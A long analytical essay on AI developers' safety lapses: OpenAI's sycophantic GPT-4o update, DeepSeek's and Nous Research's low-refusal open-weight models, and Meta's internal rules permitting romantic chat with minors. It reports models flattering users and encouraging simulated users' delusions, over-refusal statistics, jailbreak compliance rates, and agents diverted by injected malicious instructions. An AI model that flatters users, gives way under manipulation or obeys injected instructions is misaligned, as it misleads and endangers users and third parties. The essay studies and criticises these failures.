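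This was mostly a failure to learn. OpenAI overrode testers who said the model felt slightly off, but nobody had asked the decision-makers to approve a model identified as sycophantic. They trusted users' approval over experts' unease, when users' approval was part of what had gone wrong. OpenAI would have been rejecting the lesson if it had run a sycophancy test, seen a bad result and released the update anyway.

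This verdict depends on OpenAI's own account, though that account does include the testers' doubts, its most damaging detail.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, describes the test OpenAI had since built to fill the gap, which scores answers in realistic conversations for sycophancy. On a fixed set of messages, the version of GPT-4o then in use scored 0.145, against 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model (lower is better). Early trials with real users found 69% less sycophancy among free users and 75% less among paying ones. The comparison was with ordinary GPT-4o, not the withdrawn update, so even after the rollback, users had a model that scored nearly three times as high for sycophancy as GPT-5's fast model.

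OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. *GPT-5s Are Alive* objects that a model trained this way may learn to flatter people without their noticing, which would be more dangerous in the long run, though it accepts that subtler flattery was a large improvement in the short run. If OpenAI used similar graders for training and testing, both could miss hidden flattery, so independent tests are stronger evidence here than the company's own.

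In October 2025, about half a year after the withdrawal, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests for emotional reliance, one of the subjects the launch process had not covered in April. OpenAI was still adding to its fixes long after the complaints had died down, which is better evidence of learning than the quick rollback.

### Whether the lesson reached other developers

Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in June and early July 2025, about two months after OpenAI withdrew the update. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) reported Anthropic's half of the work in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. They used one Claude model to play users in more than a thousand long conversations and another to score the results. Sycophancy was a problem to some degree in every model except OpenAI's o3.

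The worst cases involved simulated users with apparent delusions. Models typically pushed back at first and suggested getting help, then became encouraging after the user had ignored the advice for a few turns. This was especially common in GPT-4.1 and in Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4. Even o3, under instructions that emphasised empathy, went along with a simulated cancer patient who believed her oncologist was poisoning her. Bowman and colleagues warn that the absolute scores mean little, because they depend on which situations the simulated user happened to explore.

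Anthropic had published on sycophancy in 2023 and still had one of the most sycophantic models two years later, so knowing about the problem was not enough to fix it. The flattery itself is easier to forgive because developers still couldn't reliably remove sycophancy. But they could measure it by then, which makes OpenAI's lack of a test in April harder to excuse.

OpenAI's half of the exchange covered jailbreaks, hallucination, scheming and conflicting instructions, but not sycophancy. In its report on the exchange, OpenAI (2025) called the GPT-5 results its "first public evaluations" of sycophancy.

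Anthropic now publishes sycophancy scores too. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gives it an average of 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, against 1.77 for Opus 5. This owes little to the GPT-4o affair, since Anthropic was studying sycophancy well before it. Google's models show that sycophancy can return. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found mean scores of 1.43 for Gemini's 2.0 generation, 1.83 for 2.5 and 1.48 for 3.0. The rise was statistically reliable but small, and the later fall only brought Gemini back to about where it started.

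These scores can't be compared across companies because each comes from a different test. Researchers also don't fully agree on what to count as sycophancy. One common benchmark, ELEPHANT, measures "social sycophancy", which includes validating the user's feelings and taking the user's side in a quarrel, whichever side that is. Results may also depend on how people reach the model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) put matched questions to four models through their chat apps and through the direct connections that programmers use, and found that social sycophancy differed between the two. Bowman and colleagues tested models only through the programmers' connections, so their findings may not describe ChatGPT or the Claude app.

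Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, object that ELEPHANT can penalise ordinary kindness. Their own benchmark scores warmth separately from giving in to the user. In each of 500 scenarios, a simulated user sends five messages pressing for agreement or sympathy, adapting them to the replies, and a judge model grades the whole conversation. The eight widely used models they tested tended to give in under sustained pressure. The test is probably harder than everyday conversation, because the researchers built each scenario twice and preferred the version that another model had failed.

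When the researchers told the same models to put accuracy first, the models over-corrected and became cold towards the user. Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that no developer has an established way to remove the fault through training, since even carefully filtered training data can produce it.

### What users wanted

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users asked for the old model back, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers. These users may have missed its warmth, its writing style or simply a familiar routine rather than flattery, since the GPT-4o they asked for was not the version OpenAI had withdrawn in April. If warmth was the attraction, a developer could in principle supply it without the false agreement, though the *FIGS* results suggest that this is hard.

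There is better evidence of demand for sycophancy itself. *From Preference Data to Personalization* cites work by Cheng and colleagues showing that people can prefer and trust flattering advice about their dealings with others, which gives developers a reason to keep supplying it. The April trial also suggested that users liked flattery. But within two days of the full release, users' reactions helped persuade OpenAI that something was wrong. People may like a flattering answer when they rate it alone, yet dislike constant flattery after a weekend of using the model. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction for roughly this reason.

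Demand for sycophancy therefore seems real, but it partly reflects how developers ask users, and the same caution applies to demand for less filtered models. Even so, it gives developers a commercial motive to leave sycophancy unfixed. After 2025 OpenAI can no longer say it lacks a test for sycophancy, so ignorance will be a much weaker defence if it ships another sycophantic model because users like it.

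## Open-weight models that refuse little: weak training or a choice

OpenAI could withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o within days because the model ran on OpenAI's own machines. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that option on release, because anyone can download, run and retrain the model's parameters. After that, how often the model refuses harmful requests depends on its training and on any filters that the people running it add.

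DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has released several open-weight models that give harmful answers under light pressure, although it describes such answers as a flaw in its own reports. Nous Research, an American company, tunes its Hermes models to refuse less and advertises this. A test can show how often each model refuses, but not whether the developer tried to prevent harmful answers and failed, never tried, or wanted a model that answers nearly everything.

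### What outside tests of DeepSeek found

The best-known test came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US standards institute NIST. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported how three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) compared with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. When CAISI combined openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak (a technique for getting a model to ignore its safety training), R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the US models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely, on average, than those built on the US models to follow malicious instructions designed to divert them from the user's task.

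CAISI had a political reason to look for faults. A White House plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and the announcement quotes the commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI also ran the weights itself rather than using DeepSeek's own service, which has an additional filter. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are available only through services that their makers control, so their scores may include protection from outside the model. The 94% figure is therefore a reasonable guide for a business that hosts R1-0528 itself, but it probably overstates what a user of DeepSeek's app could obtain.

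DeepSeek released its V4 models in April 2026. CAISI (2026) evaluated the capability and cost of the larger one, V4 Pro, but published no safety results for it. CAISI did test whether attackers could hijack agents built on a rival Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that V4 Pro refused every direct harmful request but complied almost every time when manipulated, partly because of a weakness already publicly known from an earlier DeepSeek model.

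A newer comparison comes from Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test with 100 human-written conversations for each kind of harm, about half of them adversarial. A model passes on a harmful request if it refuses or offers some safer kind of help. The pass rates for five kinds of harm were:

| Model | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | Coercive control | Non-sexual harm to children | Copyright |
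|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam (Reflection) | 83.3% | 86.2% | 90.6% | 87.5% | 85.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 78.1% | 85.1% | 81.7% | 83.6% | 88.5% |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 65.7% | 73.6% | 83.3% | 77.8% | 80.4% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 63.0% | 75.3% | 80.9% | 80.7% | 80.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 59.9% | 63.5% | 75.0% | 72.8% | 74.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.5% | 56.6% | 62.6% | 57.0% | 65.1% |
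| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24.4% | 48.0% | 57.8% | 43.0% | 56.9% |

Reflection wrote the test and trained Beam with a similar scoring rule, so Beam's lead is somewhat suspect. The scoring is also strict, since an answer that leaves out the dangerous details still counts as a failure. The strict scoring and the adversarial conversations may explain why V4 Pro did much worse here than on Struppek and colleagues' direct requests. Reflection had less reason to favour one DeepSeek model over another, and the newer V4.1 Flash refused more than V4 Flash in all five columns.

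*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from another developer, makes DeepSeek look less unusual. It compared four open models on the same tasks, which involved using software tools. DeepSeek's V4 Flash fully refused 49.6% of the 254 malicious tasks, compared with 62.2% for GLM-5.2 and 57.5% for Kimi K3. The developer's own model refused the fewest, at 46.9%, so the result is hard to dismiss as marketing.

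### What DeepSeek knew about its own models

The technical report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) has a long section on safety. Some of its scores date from April 2025, about three months after DeepSeek released R1, so people could download the model well before they could read these results.

The section describes a filter that runs on DeepSeek's own service and is not part of the downloadable weights. After each exchange, software compares the user's question with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to another DeepSeek model, V3, to check against eleven written safety standards. The system withdraws the answer if V3 finds a violation.

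DeepSeek tested R1 with and without the filter. Its staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the questions and rejected 5.6%. With it, unsafe answers fell to 8.5% and rejections rose to 27.3%. The filter prevented about two-thirds of the unsafe answers, while the share of safe, relevant answers fell only from 69.2% to 64.2%.

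On HarmBench, a public safety test, R1 scored 89.3 with the filter and 35.0 without it. The lower figure is less bad than it sounds, because DeepSeek traced R1's low score mainly to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics.

The report advises developers who offer R1 as a service to add a similar filter. DeepSeek evidently understood that the weights lacked a protection its own users had. It also knew that an open-weight model could do better, because it had put its 1,120 questions to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. That model gave unsafe answers to 13.8% and rejected 5.4%, so it was unsafe about half as often as R1 alone without rejecting more. (DeepSeek's figures for rivals include any filters on their services, so Qwen's weights alone might have scored worse.)

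A year later, the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) listed evaluations of Chinese writing, search, office work and coding in its contents, but no safety evaluation. DeepSeek may have tested the models without publishing the results. The South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* (2025) cites a single anonymous source who said, months before V4 existed, that the company had run internal tests for severe risks.

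### Resources, national norms or priorities

A lack of resources is the most charitable explanation, and it fits R1 best. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes R1 as a model without extensive safety training and reports some evidence that it was substantially less safe than V3. A company in a hurry to release a reasoning model might well have skipped that training.

But an outside group was able to make R1 safer quickly, even without access to DeepSeek's training process. Within about two months of R1's release, *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) presented safer versions of the whole R1 series, released by the AI arm of the telecoms company China Unicom, with no notable loss of reasoning ability. The safety improvement was measured on a Chinese-language benchmark, so it may not carry over to English or to skilled attackers.

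Money is an even weaker explanation for V4. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 32 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. The company had people rate the formatting of the model's office documents and surveyed 85 of its own developers and researchers about using the model for coding. It already had 1,120 safety questions and a way to score the answers, and running them again would have cost very little by comparison. Making a model resist manipulation is harder. It takes specialists and repeated rounds of attack and retraining, so a shortage of specialists might explain part of V4's weakness.

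National norms do explain which content DeepSeek filters. Its review instructions tell V3 to look for violations of local policies, glorification of "counter-mainstream culture" and advice on getting around network restrictions. NIST also reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models. DeepSeek clearly doesn't object to controlling a model's output. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to companies that offer services to the public in China, which may have given DeepSeek a reason to put more effort into its service than into the weights.

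However, Chinese developers differ widely from one another. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) put Chinese-language safety questions to four Chinese models and judged unsafe 23.6% of the answers from DeepSeek-V3.2, 11.1% from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and 28.4% from Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek in China, xAI in the United States and Mistral in Europe. Official attitudes in China are also changing. In September 2026 the newsletter *AI Safety in China* (2026) reported that the country's AI regulator had flagged risks from loss of control and from AI in biology, and that GLM-5.3 had come out in stages. National norms may explain why Chinese companies publish so little about severe risks, but not why DeepSeek's model gave more unsafe answers than Alibaba's.

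DeepSeek may have chosen to make its models refuse little, but probably not on principle. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) found that its language models handled direct harmful questions well, gave way under jailbreaks and differed considerably in safety between Chinese and English. A company that objected to refusals on principle wouldn't train its models to refuse direct requests, and its objection wouldn't depend on the language.

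DeepSeek most likely gave safety a low priority, which led to different kinds of failure at different times. It plausibly had not learned the safety lesson when it released R1 in January 2025, since nothing published shows that the people who approved the release had seen the results. Before releasing V4 Pro, DeepSeek had measured the weakness, told other companies to guard against it and seen a jailbreak for V3.2 circulate publicly, yet V4 Pro had the same weakness. DeepSeek seems to have known the reason for the norm and declined to follow it, though internal records could still show that the warning never reached whoever approved V4. V4.1 Flash's higher refusal rates suggest that DeepSeek has since put more work into safety, perhaps because it changed its mind or because customers complained.

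### The principled case for refusing less

Nous Research has been open about its reasons, which go back at least to Eric Hartford's May 2023 essay *Uncensored Models*. Hartford is a software engineer who had released some of the first popular models without built-in refusals, at a time when such models were far weaker than today's. He accepted that refusals were good for general use but objected to having no alternative.

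Part of the argument concerns needless refusals, which researchers call *over-refusal*. A novelist may need a convincing murderer, a nurse may need to know which dose is lethal, and someone who trains content moderators needs examples of hate speech. Developers have measured over-refusal for years. *OR-Bench* (2024), an early benchmark for it, also included toxic prompts, which reveal whether a model avoids over-refusal by answering everything.

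Over-refusal still happens. In Reflection's own test, Beam complied with 87.7% of clearly harmless requests and 70.8% of harmless requests on borderline subjects, or 81.5% of harmless requests overall. It refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful ones. If one request in 100 were harmful, then out of 10,000 requests Beam would stop about 89 harmful ones and turn away about 1,830 harmless ones, roughly 20 harmless requests for each harmful one. The real ratio is probably much lower, because the test's harmless requests deal with sensitive subjects and most ordinary requests do not. But people with a legitimate need to ask about sensitive subjects have the fewest other places to go.

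Refusals also hinder legitimate research. Beam refused 4.9% of the questions in an advanced biology test meant for research scientists. Its accuracy was 37.9% with refusals counted as wrong answers and 39.8% with them excluded. The average loss is small, but refusals could repeatedly affect the same few people, such as those who study dangerous pathogens to develop treatments. Security researchers could face the same problem because they have to understand an attack before they can defend against it.

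Hartford also appealed to autonomy. He compared a model running on his own computer to his car or his knife, which he can use as he likes. On this view, an adult who reads an answer in private harms nobody, the law already punishes people who go on to commit a crime, and a developer that makes a model refuse is supervising strangers without their consent.

The strongest strand, to my mind's neutral reader as much as to Hartford's followers, concerns whose values a filter contains.

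 Hartford complained that the popular models of 2023 reflected American popular culture and the politics of the companies behind them, and he wanted Christians, Muslims, Democrats and Republicans each to be able to have a model of their own. DeepSeek's filter supports his point better than anything he could cite at the time. Its standards prohibit bomb-making advice and also advice on evading network restrictions, which in China means evading state censorship. A user who accepts that developers should decide what a model may say has to accept that some of them will decide like this. (Elon Musk's equation of safety with censorship is a cruder version of the same complaint.)

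Nous turned these ideas into a benchmark called RefusalBench. According to the *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025), Nous staff identified 32 categories of request that leading models typically refuse, wrote 166 prompts and used Anthropic's Sonnet 4 to identify refusals. A higher score means fewer refusals, except in three categories where a refusal counts as correct: harm specific to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide and self-harm.

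These exceptions make Nous's position more reasonable, but they also weaken its claim to be neutral. Like every other developer, Nous has decided which requests a model should refuse, though its list is shorter. The exception for suicide even overrides the autonomy of the user, who is the person at risk.

### Why the scores don't reveal the reason

Hermes 4 scored 57.1 on RefusalBench when it reasoned before answering and 43.2 when it didn't. Grok 4 scored 51.3, DeepSeek V3 28.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro 24.2, Sonnet 4 17.0 and GPT-5 11.3. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date, but it illustrates how hard it is to infer a developer's policy from a score.

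Scores alone don't reliably show a developer's views on refusal. Switching on reasoning raised Hermes 4's score by 13.9 points, though Nous's policy was the same in both modes. That increase was nearly as large as the 15.1-point gap between DeepSeek V3 and Hermes 4 without reasoning. If DeepSeek V3's score suggested that DeepSeek held a milder version of Nous's views, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score would suggest the same about Google, since it was only four points lower.

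Using several tests helps a little. If a model refuses direct requests but fails under manipulation, as V4 Pro did, its developer probably wanted some refusals, because refusals seldom appear without training. But this pattern doesn't show whether the developer lacked the skill to make the refusals robust or didn't think the work worthwhile. A high refusal rate doesn't prove that a developer took much care, either. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, refusal rates alone did not explain which models were safest. The evidence that distinguishes DeepSeek from Nous is what the two companies wrote about their aims and what DeepSeek had measured before it released V4.

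### Harm to people who never chose the model

Hartford's comparison with a knife works best when the only person at risk is the user. Many of the harms in Reflection's test fall on somebody else, such as the target of a fraud or a partner the user wants to control. These people didn't agree to the user's terms, and the user's promise to take responsibility is worth little to them if nobody can identify the user or the damage is too great to repair.

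Releasing a model's weights also makes any mistake permanent, because, as Struppek and colleagues point out, nobody can patch the copies that people already hold. A company that runs a model as a service can tighten a filter after the first reports of harm, or loosen one that annoys people. A developer that is unsure whether a safeguard is needed therefore has more reason to include it in an open-weight model than in a hosted one, even if Hartford is right about most requests.

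Defenders of open release reply that one more model changes little, because the same information is available from other models or a library. Reflection uses a version of this argument when it rates the biological risk of its model Beam as "Limited", a rating it defines by comparison with similar open-weight models. Beam scored 61% on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, the highest of 13 open models and well above the 31% reference score for human experts. But GLM-5.2 had scored 60.7%, so Beam added almost nothing on that measure.

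The reply is sound for any single release, but it can justify a long series of them. If each developer compares its model only with the latest open models, each step looks small while the total risk grows. The reply also supports publishing weights better than it supports leaving out refusals. A developer can release a very knowledgeable model and still train it to refuse requests for help with a weapon. Determined users may get past that training, but it still stops people who act on impulse or lack the skill or patience to look further.

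The number of needless refusals worth accepting should therefore depend on the size of the harm. Twenty might be tolerable to stop one serious attempt at a biological weapon, but absurd to prevent an insult. The principled case against refusals is strong for broad filters on offensive or embarrassing content, but weak where a single answer could help injure people who had no say in the matter.

### Remedies for a model with no single operator

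Once people have copied a model, no single company can fix every copy. The sites that distribute it, the businesses that offer it to the public and the developers who set the norms each control part of what happens to it.

Most people get their models from hosting sites. NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models from such sites had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Hosting sites can remove a model, label it or make people request access. In 2022, Hugging Face first restricted and then disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from an abusive message board.

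Removing a model from a site doesn't delete existing copies, and users can move to another site. In May 2025 Civitai, which hosts image-generation models, banned models made to depict real people. Two months later the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved thousands of them to Hugging Face. A rule shared by the large sites would work better, particularly for models with one obviously harmful purpose. Such a rule is harder to write for DeepSeek V4 or Hermes 4, which people mostly use for ordinary work. A site could more reasonably require the developers of widely downloaded models to publish safety results, which would at least have exposed the gap in DeepSeek's V4 report.

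Businesses that offer a model to the public can add the protection that its weights lack. DeepSeek recommends this for R1, and Hartford similarly told people to add safeguards before offering his later models as a service. So a developer with weak training and a principled opponent of built-in refusals agree that the business should install the filter. Lawmakers could make this a legal duty. The business knows its customers, so it can match the filter to them, and it can repair the filter when it fails. A hospital, for example, could allow questions that a homework app blocks.

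The drawback is probably manageable, judging by the five-point loss of safe answers that DeepSeek measured. The larger problem is that a duty on deployers would not cover people who run a model on their own computers, as someone planning serious harm could choose to do. The duty would mostly prevent careless and casual harm. It also leaves open who is responsible for modified versions. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on the duties of its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Tuning a model to refuse less usually takes far less than that.

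Developers can also revise norms that make models refuse too much, and negotiation with objectors like Nous would start there. DeepSeek's tests suggest there is room to do this. OpenAI's o1 gave unsafe answers to 9.0% of the questions and rejected 50.4%, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave unsafe answers to 10.7% and rejected only 3.6%. If those figures are right, most of o1's rejections added very little safety. In *K2-Horizon*, GLM-5.2 refused the largest share of malicious tasks and wrongly refused about one in 57 harmless tasks.

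Reflection's experience shows why developers still release models that refuse too much. One stage of Beam's safety training made it better at refusing harmful requests and worse at answering harmless ones, and the next stage partly reversed both changes. In an earlier experiment, using a model five times larger for the safety training cut needless refusals by 48.7%, while the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. Smaller developers may therefore find over-refusal harder to avoid, which is a reason for larger ones to share their methods and training data.

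Fewer needless refusals would remove much of the ordinary demand for uncensored models, but they would not change the behavior of a developer like DeepSeek, which never complained that the norm was too strict. Agreement with Nous would be easiest on harm to children and trafficking, where its benchmark already counts a refusal as correct. The benchmark makes three such exceptions, and none covers biological or chemical weapons.

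## Meta's written rules for romantic chat with minors

Nous Research advertises that its models refuse less, whereas Meta kept its looser rules private. Meta's stated policies prohibited content that sexualises children, but its internal rules let its chatbots flirt with children until a reporter asked about the rules in August 2025.

The rules covered the Meta AI assistant and the "characters" with invented personalities that people can talk to on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta makes some of these characters, and users make the rest.

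### What the rules allowed

On 14 August 2025, the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz described a Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document was more than 200 pages long and defined which answers Meta's staff and contractors should accept when they built and trained its chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

These standards allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Chatbots could also tell children that their bodies were attractive, including an eight-year-old in one approved example. The standards barred chatbots from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, and *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* quotes a further rule against describing sexual actions to a child during role-play. Other passages let chatbots argue that Black people are less intelligent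 than white people, or invent a story about a living person's illness as long as they said the story was untrue.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman Andy Stone told Horwitz that such conversations with children should never have been allowed, and that the examples were errors that contradicted Meta's policies. He admitted Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta had removed the passages on flirting and romance with children after Reuters sent its questions earlier that month. It had not revised the other passages Reuters asked about, and it declined to share the new version.

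Two weeks later another spokesperson, Stephanie Otway, gave a rather different account. *Meta updates chatbot rules to avoid inappropriate topics with teen users* (Zeff, 2025) reports that she acknowledged the chatbots had been able to discuss romance, self-harm and eating disorders with teenagers in ways Meta had considered appropriate, and that Meta now saw this as a mistake. Her account fits better with the fact that lawyers and an ethicist had approved the document.

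### Whether Meta knew of the harm

The first of the four sorting questions is easy to answer here. Developers didn't need to release a chatbot to learn that adults shouldn't court children, and Meta's stated policies already prohibited sexualised role-play between adults and minors. The Wall Street Journal had also reported in April 2025 that a chatbot using the wrestler John Cena's voice took part in a graphic sexual scenario with a tester posing as a 14-year-old girl. Meta's written rules continued to permit romantic chat with minors for another three months.

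It is harder to tell from the document what its approvers knew. Someone had thought about where to draw the line, since the rules changed at age 13 and stopped short of sexual acts. But a lawyer could have approved the 200 pages without reading every example. The standards also warned that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so the approvers may have seen those answers as outer limits that the product would rarely reach. On this evidence alone, Meta might simply have written a bad rule.

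Better evidence came from a lawsuit that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, filed against Meta in 2023 over the design of its social media platforms. He later asked for the company's chatbot records too. Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reports that he won them at a hearing on 7 November 2025, over Meta's objection that the request was infeasible so close to trial.

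Some of the records became public on 26 January 2026. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes emails from January 2024 in which Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, called it indefensible to offer adults romantic characters who were under 18. Antigone Davis, the global safety head, agreed that this sexualised minors. In March 2024 an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for a control that would let parents turn the chatbots off, but that the generative AI managers had refused, citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. At the time, other staff were working on romance chatbots that under-18s would be allowed to use. Nick Clegg, who ran global policy, worried that sexual conversation might become teenagers' main use of the companions.

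Parts of the same record help Meta. One employee relayed that Zuckerberg wanted explicit conversations blocked for at least the younger teenagers and didn't want adults to have romances with under-18 characters. Stone relied on this when he accused the state of cherry-picking. Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages cited in the filing, so the court has his views second-hand. Sinha's warning was about adults talking to childlike characters, which is a different danger from children talking to flirtatious characters.

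Meta's specialists had asked for parental controls, and employees said the request reached the company's top leadership, which turned it down. Meta therefore seems to have chosen not to follow the norm when it offered romantic chatbots to teenagers without them. The example about the eight-year-old is less clear. It may have been a bad rule that nobody checked, since nothing published shows that a senior manager read it and thought it acceptable.

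Meta's motives look mixed. According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024, Zuckerberg wanted to stress choice and "non-censorship" and to be less restrictive than his staff proposed, which sounds like disagreement with the norm. The Wall Street Journal also reported that he said he had missed out on Snapchat and TikTok and would not miss out on this, which sounds like a commercial motive.

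Parental controls take time to build, but Meta could have closed the characters to teenagers at any point, as it eventually did.

### The attorneys general's unanswered question

On 27 May 2025 the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) and counterparts from 27 other states wrote to Meta about the Wall Street Journal's findings. They first asked whether Meta had removed guardrails to allow sexual or romantic role-play "with users". They also asked whether under-18s could still use these features and whether Meta intended to stop them.

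The Tennessee Attorney General's press release, *TN Attorney General Skrmetti Joins Coalition Urging Meta to Protect Kids*, rephrased the first question as whether Meta had "intentionally removed safeguards" to allow sexual role-play with minors. This is a graver charge than the letter's, because it suggests that Meta deliberately took a protection away from children. The letter treats children's exposure more as a side effect. It says that Meta appeared to have loosened its limits on purpose to permit explicit romantic role-play, after staff had warned that minors would get access too. If so, Meta knew about the danger to children and accepted it.

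The attorneys general asked for answers by 10 June. No reply from Meta has become public. The closest thing to an answer is the summary of the February 2024 meeting, where Zuckerberg reportedly wanted to let adults have "racier" conversations. This suggests that Meta deliberately loosened its rules for adults, but it doesn't show that Meta set out to remove a protection for minors.

### What Meta changed and when

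Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation the day after Horwitz's report. On 25 August, attorneys general from 44 jurisdictions sent a letter warning Meta and other AI companies that if they knowingly harmed children, they would answer for it (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025). The letter also cites lawsuits over chatbots linked to Google and Character.ai. In September, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Meta and several other companies to explain how they test for and limit harm to young users of companion chatbots.

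Meta's changes for teenagers came in steps over the following 14 months:

| Date | What Meta did | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early August 2025 | Removed the passages on romance with children | Reuters had asked about them |
| 29 August 2025 | Began training chatbots to avoid romance, self-harm and eating disorders with teenagers, and closed some characters to them | Reuters' report 15 days earlier, the 44 attorneys general's letter 4 days earlier |
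| 17 October 2025 | Announced parental controls | Meta had opposed New Mexico's request for chatbot records a week earlier |
| 23 January 2026 | Announced a worldwide pause on teenagers' access to characters | The New Mexico trial was days away |
| April 2026 | Let parents see the topics their teenagers raised with Meta AI | A New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million on 24 March |
| July 2026 | Added alerts to parents about suicide and self-harm | The second New Mexico trial had ended in mid-June |
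| 5 October 2026 | Extended parental supervision to the separate Meta AI app | A judge had ordered Meta to pay $567 million on 6 August |

The dates don't prove that each pressure caused the change after it. Two reports preceded the changes of 29 August, Horwitz's and one in the Washington Post. MediaPost's *Meta Responds To Child Safety Concerns With AI Chatbot Training* notes that the Post had found Meta's chatbots coaching teenage accounts through suicide, so the new rule on self-harm may be more a response to the Post's report than to Horwitz's. Meta had promised the April feature in October, so the March verdict can't be its only cause.

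The January pause is the most suggestive. In *Meta halts teen access to AI characters*, Oreskovic (2026) points out that Meta disclosed it quietly, in an update to an old blog post, just before the trial. The internal emails became public three days later. In the updated post, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, Mosseri and Wang (2025), the heads of Instagram and of Meta's AI work, gave another reason for the pause. They said that the company was building a better version of the characters and wanted the parental controls to apply to the new version.

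The court cases mainly concerned social media, so the money is a poor measure of what the chatbot rules cost Meta. The March verdict matters here because the state won by showing that Meta misled the public about how safe its platforms were for young people. Fortune (2026) reports that the jury found 75,000 violations of New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act, which works out to $5,000 per violation. This kind of law is well suited to cases where a company secretly departs from what it says publicly, because it makes the company liable for the difference.

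In the August ruling, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to keep children in New Mexico from romantic or sexualised exchanges with its chatbots, and to stop adults from using them to simulate such exchanges with a child, according to Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones (2026) in *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (2026) reports that he did not order changes to Meta's recommendation algorithm, because they would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

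### Exposure as a remedy for a hidden departure

Exposure can work quickly on a company that secretly breaks a norm, because the company still claims publicly to follow it. To defend its hidden rule, Meta would have had to argue for the first time, in the middle of a scandal, that chatbots should be allowed to romance children. Senator Markey, who had written to Zuckerberg about chatbots as early as September 2023, complained that Meta revised the rules only when Reuters made them public. In fact, the threat of publication led Meta to drop the rule before the story appeared.

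This mechanism doesn't work on a company that advertises its looser rules, as xAI did with Grok, because a reporter has nothing to reveal.

Exposure didn't work on everything in Meta's document either. The same report revealed the passages on race and invented facts, and Meta had left those in place when the story ran. Sexual talk with children carried more legal risk, and the 44 attorneys general said that some of it appeared to break their criminal laws. They treated the other passages as outside the scope of their letter. Exposure probably works only if someone with power takes up the story, or at least if the company expects that to happen.

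The kind of evidence mattered too. The Wall Street Journal had shown in April what the chatbots did, yet the written permission remained in place. A company can blame a chatbot's bad answers on poor enforcement, but not once a reporter has the rule that allowed them. Exposure therefore depends on leaks and court orders, and a company caught this way has a reason to write less down.

The changes have lasted fairly well so far. Meta called the August 2025 measures interim, and The Decoder (2025) reported that they blocked teenagers from characters such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl". Five months later Meta blocked teenagers from the rest of its characters, and as of July 2026 it had not announced that it would restore access. Meta tightened the restrictions over the year after the scandal, whereas a company waiting for attention to fade would probably have loosened them.

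But attention never faded. Meta faced the New Mexico case throughout that year, so nobody has yet seen how it behaves once officials and reporters have moved on. Outsiders also have to rely mostly on Meta's word, because it has not published the revised standards.

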